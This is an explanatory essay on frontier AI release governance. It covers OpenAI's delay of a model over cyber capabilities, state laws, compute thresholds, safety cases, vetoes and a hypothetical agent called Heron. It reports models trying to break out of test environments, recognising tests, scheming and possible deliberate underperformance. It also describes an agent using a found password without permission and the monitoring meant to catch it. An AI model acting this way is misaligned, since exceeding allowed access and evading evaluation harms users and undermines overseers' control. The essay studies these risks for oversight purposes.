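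OpenAI then committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and unwanted personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, develop tests for sycophancy, let some users try models early and give feedback, and announce even small updates. Testers did not get a veto, but concerns they couldn't quantify could now count against a launch, a rule Roger Boisjoly did not have before the Challenger launch. Seventeen months after making these commitments, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns about its honesty and its failure to seek authorization, which was at least consistent with the new process.

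### The delay of Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the strictest part of its framework for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the evening of 6 August, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day, before it knew whether the model had reached the threshold. This put the burden of proof on anyone claiming that the model was below the threshold, as the Columbia investigators would have wanted.

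OpenAI spent the following weeks collecting better evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but its training data might have included some of the answers. The company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws. Human experts then had it attack a hardened browser and operating system, and both attacks succeeded. On 1 September OpenAI rated the model Critical.

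The company also had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough. In tests where people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave models very hard tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in 56% of the time, and Astra never did. The second result is impressive, but the test was modelled on an incident that had already happened, and a model might recognize it as a test. OpenAI also added more monitoring.

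Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is debatable. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the framework committed the company to pausing development at the Critical threshold, and that OpenAI had never before paused any development for safety reasons. But the pause was partial, because Astra work that met new security requirements continued.

OpenAI could argue that the new requirements were the missing standard, and that development could resume wherever they were met. A stricter reader could reply that OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached this level, and was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI interpreted the rule itself, and its announcements do not name the people who did so or mention any disagreement among them.

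OpenAI also introduced a rule for fast decisions during training, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Before the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, on-call staff had looked at suspicious activity and let the evaluation continue. The monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to produce their output.

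Rules like this depend on people being willing to use them. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in an October 2026 Atlantic essay that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported that Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture of moving from one launch to the next and thought a new rule wouldn't solve the problem. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

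### What American law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law to cover these decisions. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company judges whether its safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

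The duty to comply gives some of a company's promises legal force, but the company writes those promises and can change them if it publishes its reasons. It can also choose which document to put them in. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its *Preparedness Framework*, for the Californian law and the EU code. The governance framework says that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it omits the rule about halting development at the Critical threshold. The company's strictest rule on training may therefore not be legally binding. The governance framework does cover smaller disasters than the *Preparedness Framework*, though, because it uses the law's threshold of about 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

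New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers above the same revenue level to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

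Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state had required this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A yearly audit comes too late to stop a particular release, but executives who expect one have more reason to record who advised them and why they overruled anyone.

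Under these laws, the developer decides whether to train or release a model and doesn't need a licence. The laws also don't specify who inside the company must decide, so a developer could give its safety staff a veto or ignore their advice, as long as it described its procedure honestly and followed it.

### Training compute as a trigger

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will use before it begins, but can measure the model's dangerous capabilities only once the run is under way. A rule based on the number of operations can therefore apply from the day training starts.

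However, the amount of compute used to train a model is becoming a poor guide to what it can do. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms but still thought compute was perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

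A model below the threshold isn't a "frontier model" under SB 53, however capable it is, so the law doesn't require its developer to publish a report when releasing it. The law still covers the developer if it has trained, or begun to train, any model above the threshold. The developer may voluntarily publish the same information about smaller models, as Anthropic does, but it could stop doing so.

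The gap is likely to grow. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but an equally capable model would fall below that too after about fifteen months. Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more and more models that pose little danger. SB 53 instead requires a state agency to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update its definitions.

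OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* avoids the problem by using a model's capabilities, rather than a legal compute threshold, as its trigger. It would cover a small model that can break into well-defended computers, while a large one that can't might need no extra safeguards. But somebody then has to test the model and judge the results, which compute thresholds were meant to avoid. Testing and judging Astra took almost four weeks, and the people who judged the results worked for the company that wanted to release it. A regulator could use compute or revenue to decide which developers must run tests, and use the results to decide what they must do next.

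## Principles proposed for slow decisions

Developers' written procedures draw on four principles for slow decisions. A company can set its rule before the test results arrive, or require whoever wants to release a model to show that it is safe enough. It can give some people the power to stop a release, or make one named person decide and answer for the choice. These principles are meant to prevent different mistakes, so a release may be acceptable under one and not under another.

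### Rules fixed before the results

Precommitment means deciding in advance what to do if a stated condition is met. Developers' safety frameworks rely heavily on such rules, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "if-then commitments". For example, if a model can help novices make and use biological or nuclear weapons, then the developer will tighten security, control how it deploys the model and monitor its use in real time.

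Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that stock exchanges similarly stop trading when prices pass a level fixed beforehand, so nobody has to decide in a panic. Rules like this are most useful when the condition is easy to measure and the people deciding will be under pressure. Koessler and colleagues argue that a company has strong incentives to call a risk acceptable once it has seen the estimate, and that a limit set earlier can prevent this.

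NASA's managers would have found a temperature limit on Challenger's booster joints harder to dismiss if they had accepted it the summer before the launch. But NASA already had a launch constraint on the same joints, and the manager it restrained kept waiving it. Someone other than the person a precommitment restrains should therefore decide whether to grant exceptions.

Thresholds also don't help with dangers that a company's policy leaves out. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI rated it "High" under its framework, added safeguards and set up a programme to give trusted users access. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyber capabilities, so it required no precautions in response.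 Anthropic could still take precautions voluntarily.

The result also depends on who does the measuring. A model's score on such a test can change with the number of attempts and how long testers let it work. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that AI companies define the risks, write the commitments and choose the criteria for judging them. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing risk estimates among assessors to make the estimates harder to manipulate. One assessor might estimate the chance that somebody acquires a pathogen with a model's help, and another the chance that they release it, so neither controls the overall estimate.

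Companies can also rewrite their rules. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere, for example into a companion document. The developers also added 173 new commitments. If these count as strengthening, those 230 changes make up slightly less than half of the total.

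Outsiders can easily miss this. By Zhu's strict standard, the developers' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, had set a threshold for models that substantially sped up AI research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. A later version mentioned only "historical rates", and the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". Zhu classified the changes with help from language models, and no other person classified them independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The main findings held when two other models classified a sample.

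Some revision is reasonable, because a company needs to be able to correct mistakes in its early thresholds. Zhu proposes that developers list every significant change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A company could go further by applying looser rules only to models it has not begun to train, so that executives couldn't relax a rule for a model after seeing its results.

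### Safety cases and the burden of proof

With a threshold, a company may release a model unless a test shows danger. A burden of proof reverses this, so the company must withhold the model until somebody shows that it is safe enough, usually with a safety case. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), safety cases emerged in industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, developers had mostly shown that they followed set design rules. Critics thought this gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system.

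A safety case has four parts: an objective, arguments, evidence, and a scope within which the arguments hold. In an example sketched by Buhl and colleagues, the scope is a model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 1 in 10 million per year. The developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event. To support this, the developer makes narrower claims about particular dangerous abilities and backs them with test results and outside testers' reports. The developer must write a new case once the model has improved by more than a stated margin.

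Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or to doubt that the evidence supports it. A model's failure on hacking tests is evidence of inability only if the model was trying to pass, so the possibility that it failed deliberately is a defeater. The developer can answer with new evidence, or admit the doubt and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. According to the case, a model would need both basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause such harm, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

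Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, doubted that severe harm requires such stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither accident involved deception. A misaligned AI might do similar damage with one change that looked routine to the people approving it. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers used for severe financial harm.

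The reviewers also thought the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim Google DeepMind needed to make, that Gemini lacked the abilities in real use. They couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to make a deployment decision or had written it purely as research, so these gaps don't show that Google DeepMind was wrong to deploy the model.

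This review took six people about four person-months and produced only one round of criticism. Doing the same work in two weeks would take eight or nine people full-time and leave the developer no time to reply. A company that releases a model every few weeks would have to reuse most of each case for the next model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* considers it an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so fast. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners in other industries mostly consider safety cases effective, but that few empirical studies have tested this.

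The main danger is that the developer writes the case to reach a conclusion it has already chosen. Its staff decide what counts as part of the system, which doubts to mention and when an answer is good enough. They can produce a consistent argument by leaving out awkward facts, which *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* calls "pathological coherence". Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to counter this bias by setting out to show that the system was unsafe. They also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments against accepting the developer's case.

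### Making the decider show understanding

A polished safety case may persuade an executive who doesn't understand it, especially now that AI can write much of the text. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* proposes that the decision-maker sign a statement about their own understanding of the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why the company is considering it rather than another.

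For each part of the argument, the decider states whether they could explain and defend it themselves or are relying on someone else. If they are relying on someone else, they must give reasons for trusting that person. The paper calls this "warranted deference". They also list what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. An executive may not need to know how a test works if only its result matters. But if the executive doesn't understand an assumption the whole argument depends on, the company should resolve this before going ahead.

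Colleagues could check these statements, for example by asking the executive to predict how the argument would change if one piece of evidence were wrong, or to find the flaw in a plausible machine-written document. In a trial, a small team applied the method to an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use Gemini 2.5 throughout its business. The team couldn't justify that plan and reduced it to developing better controls and gathering more evidence. They designed tests of understanding but didn't try them on a decision-maker, so it isn't known whether the tests can distinguish understanding from memorising a summary.

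Executives in a large company will have to take a great deal on trust. The chief executive may rely on the head of technology, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. The paper leaves open how anyone could show that trust is justified at every step of this chain. Under the proposal, however, executives should at least say whom they are deferring to, on what and why. The usual wording of deference to expertise does not include this requirement.

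### Stop authority and its errors

Rosenbacke and colleagues compare a stop authority to a rocket launch, where every station answers in turn and a single "no-go" can hold the launch. Whoever objects doesn't have to win an argument first. Like a deckhand's power to suspend flights, or the third key proposed for the shuttle, this works best when stopping is safe, as it usually is when holding back a new model.

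Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue for similar vetoes over military uses of AI research. They would tie each veto to triggers set in advance, allow appeals and protect the people who use it from retaliation. In their mathematical model, vetoes lead to more restraint, but the model assumes every veto is fully enforced, so it can't show whether companies or universities would respect one. They also acknowledge that hostile actors might gain control of a veto.

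Vetoes inevitably block some safe models too. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, showed that the way an organization arranges its approvals affects which mistakes it makes. They compared hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level, with "polyarchies", where any one person's approval is enough. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, also considered committees in which at least k of n members must approve. If each member independently approves a project with probability p, the chance that the committee accepts it is

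P(k, n, p) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up for j from k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n.

Suppose a company has three reviewers. Each independently misses a dangerous model 30% of the time and objects to a safe one 10% of the time, so p, the probability that a reviewer approves a model, is 0.3 for dangerous models and 0.9 for safe ones. If any reviewer can block a release, all three must approve it. The chance of releasing a dangerous model is 0.3³, or 2.7%, and the chance of blocking a safe one is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. Other approval rules give very different results.

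| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer can block | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| The majority decides | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| Any reviewer can approve | 65.7% | 0.1% |

The best rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. Let H be the harm from releasing a dangerous model and B the benefit of releasing a safe one, and suppose that one model in ten is dangerous. Compared with a majority vote, vetoes stop another 18.9% of dangerous models and block another 24.3% of safe ones. They are better when

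0.1 × 0.189 × H > 0.9 × 0.243 × B

which means that H must be about 12 times B. If only one model in a hundred is dangerous, H must be about 127 times B. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon might well exceed either figure, but one that is slightly too flattering probably wouldn't.

This calculation assumes that the company loses the whole benefit of a safe model when it blocks one. If an objection delays the release by only two weeks, B is the benefit of having the model for those two weeks, and vetoes make sense for much smaller harms.

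Giving more people a veto makes false alarms more common. With ten reviewers of the same quality, each with a veto, the company would block 65% of safe models. Sah and Stiglitz found that as a committee grows, the best number of required approvals rises by less than the number of members added. A company that keeps adding reviewers should therefore eventually stop giving each of them a veto.

### When reviewers share the same evidence

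The 2.7% figure assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, studied jurors whose mistakes aren't independent because they share the same evidence. As such a jury grows, its chance of a correct majority verdict approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading, which is usually below 100%.

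The same can happen to people reviewing a model. Suppose that 20% of dangerous models recognize the tests and behave well, which fools all three reviewers. With the other 80%, each reviewer independently misses the danger 12.5% of the time. Each reviewer still misses 30% of dangerous models overall, but the chance that all three miss one is now

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20.2%

This is more than seven times the earlier figure. A majority vote would release 23.4% of dangerous models, so the vetoes now stop only about 3 more in every 100. If the reviewers' false alarms are still independent, the vetoes still block 27.1% of safe models. With one model in ten dangerous, H would have to be about 67 times B to justify the vetoes, compared with 12 times before. Even with a hundred more reviewers, at least 20% of dangerous models would still be released.

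A company would therefore gain more from new kinds of evidence than from more approvals. One reviewer could run tests that outsiders designed, another could study the model's internal workings, and a third could read records of staff using it for real work. The reviewers would still make some of the same mistakes, but the second and third might find problems in a model that had behaved well in the tests.

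Reviewers with three weeks can also explain their reasons to one another. Sah and Stiglitz assume instead that each passes on only a yes or a no, because sharing all their information would take too many resources. Reviewers should form their own views before they confer, because an early opinion from a respected colleague could influence everyone else's. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend this order, and began their own review by having each member read the safety case and note concerns separately.

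### A named decider who answers dissent

When people still disagree after explaining their evidence, somebody has to decide. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to make every important decision and record it before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse the decision. Someone would later add the outcome. Anyone who overrode a warning would be named, but the public wouldn't learn who had given the warning, so junior staff could object more safely.

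This arrangement suits questions that no expert can settle, such as how much risk to accept. Requiring written answers to objections could also bring the objections to senior people's attention. If Thiokol's managers had had to send Challenger's launch director their engineers' written objection and a written answer to it, he would have known about the objection, which by his own account would have stopped him.

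Rosenbacke and colleagues want later reviews to judge whether the decision was reasonable, whatever its outcome. Otherwise, executives might behave like a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. An executive who disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty and answered the warnings should be able to use that record to defend the decision, even if the release went badly.

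A determined executive can still write a poor answer and release the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that if the record can't lead to any consequence, "the name is decoration". Staff might also record objections only after the decision, when it is too late to change it. The paper therefore regards the number of decisions that changed after a challenge as better evidence of control than the number of releases stopped.

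An outside approver could reject a poor answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest starting with published records, which a company can introduce on its own. A contract could later give an outside supervisor the power to stop a release, and a law could eventually make the arrangement permanent. Banking supervision also began as an agreement among banks and later became law. But an outside approver may know less than the company, and each may relax because the other is checking. The FAA's trust in Boeing had that effect in the case of the 737 MAX.

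### One release under five principles

A hypothetical release shows where the principles conflict. A developer has finished Heron, an agent that does long office tasks on customers' computers. Customers are reasonably happy with the developer's current agent, but a rival will launch its own new agent in ten days.

A year ago the developer promised extra safeguards for any model that solved more than half of a set of hacking problems, and Heron solves 44%. The lead evaluator, who knows Heron best, thinks it is ready. A security reviewer disagrees, because in 3 of 400 long test tasks Heron found a password in a file and used it without asking. The safety case relies on monitoring software to catch this, but nobody has tested the software on tasks this long.

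| Principle | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to expertise | Release | The person who knows the model best thinks it is ready |
| Precommitment | Release | Heron is below the hacking threshold, and no threshold covers passwords |
| Burden of proof | Hold | The untested monitoring is an unanswered defeater |
| Stop authority | Hold | The security reviewer objects |
| Accountable decider | Either | The chief executive may release Heron after answering the objection in writing, unless an outside approver refuses |

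Small changes could reverse the first two verdicts. The security reviewer found the password problem and may know more about it than the lead evaluator, so a company that deferred to the reviewer would hold the release. If Heron had solved 52% of the hacking problems, the developer would have had to add safeguards. But these would have been designed to stop customers from using Heron for hacking, and might not have addressed the password problem at all.

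The burden of proof blocks the release until the developer has tested the monitoring and shown that the results are good enough. The stop authority lets the security reviewer veto the release, and that veto lasts until the reviewer withdraws it, which may never happen.

Suppose the developer spends a week on the test and finds that the monitoring catches 90% of unauthorized password use. If customers give Heron a million long tasks a month, it will use a password without permission about 7,500 times, and the monitoring will miss 750 of these. The estimate is based on only three cases, so the true figure could easily be half or twice that. More tests would make the estimate more precise, but they couldn't show whether 750 is acceptable.

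The chief executive has to make that judgement, and has more options than yes or no. The company could release Heron to twenty organizations first, with its access to stored passwords switched off. The security reviewer could suggest this but couldn't order it, and the precommitment wouldn't have led the company to consider it.

### Combining the principles

The developer could use all four principles together. A model that crossed the hacking threshold would always need extra safeguards, but a model below it would still need a safety case. The developer would name the reviewers in advance and let them hold the release while a serious defeater remained unanswered. The chief executive would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and would answer any dissent in writing.

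Giving reviewers a veto can conflict with holding the chief executive accountable for release decisions, because a chief executive can't fairly answer for withholding a model that somebody else has blocked. But if the chief executive could override every veto, the reviewers would only be advising. The developer could instead send disputed vetoes to the board's safety committee or an outside body. Whichever one heard the dispute would answer for the delay if it upheld the veto, and if it lifted the veto, the chief executive would still have to decide whether to release the model.

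Every extra check also makes it more likely that the developer will block a safe model. If four independent checks each wrongly stop 10% of safe models, together they stop 34%. This may be tolerable if most holds last a week and end with a useful test, but much less tolerable if they are permanent. Reviewers who hold a release should therefore say, as far as they can, what evidence would satisfy them. Those who can't yet quantify their concern, as Roger Boisjoly couldn't, could at least name the test that would help.

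Under this arrangement, the developer should still defer to experts on technical questions in the review. People who understand the tests should decide whether the planted password cases resembled real ones and whether the 90% detection rate would hold for other kinds of task. The chief executive may decide that 750 missed cases a month are acceptable, but may not change the estimate to 75. If specialists disagree about the number, they can rerun the test, and if they still disagree, the chief executive should see both estimates.

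The developer should also defer to the people on duty when something goes wrong after release. If Heron starts misusing passwords at one of the twenty organizations at three in the morning, the on-call engineer should be able to shut it down without first finding the executive who accepted the risk. The developer can prepare before launch by giving the engineer the necessary access and promising not to punish an honest mistake. Switching Heron back on is a slower decision. The safety case relied on the claim that Heron would not misuse passwords once its access was off, so the developer should find out why that claim failed and revise the case before restarting the agent.
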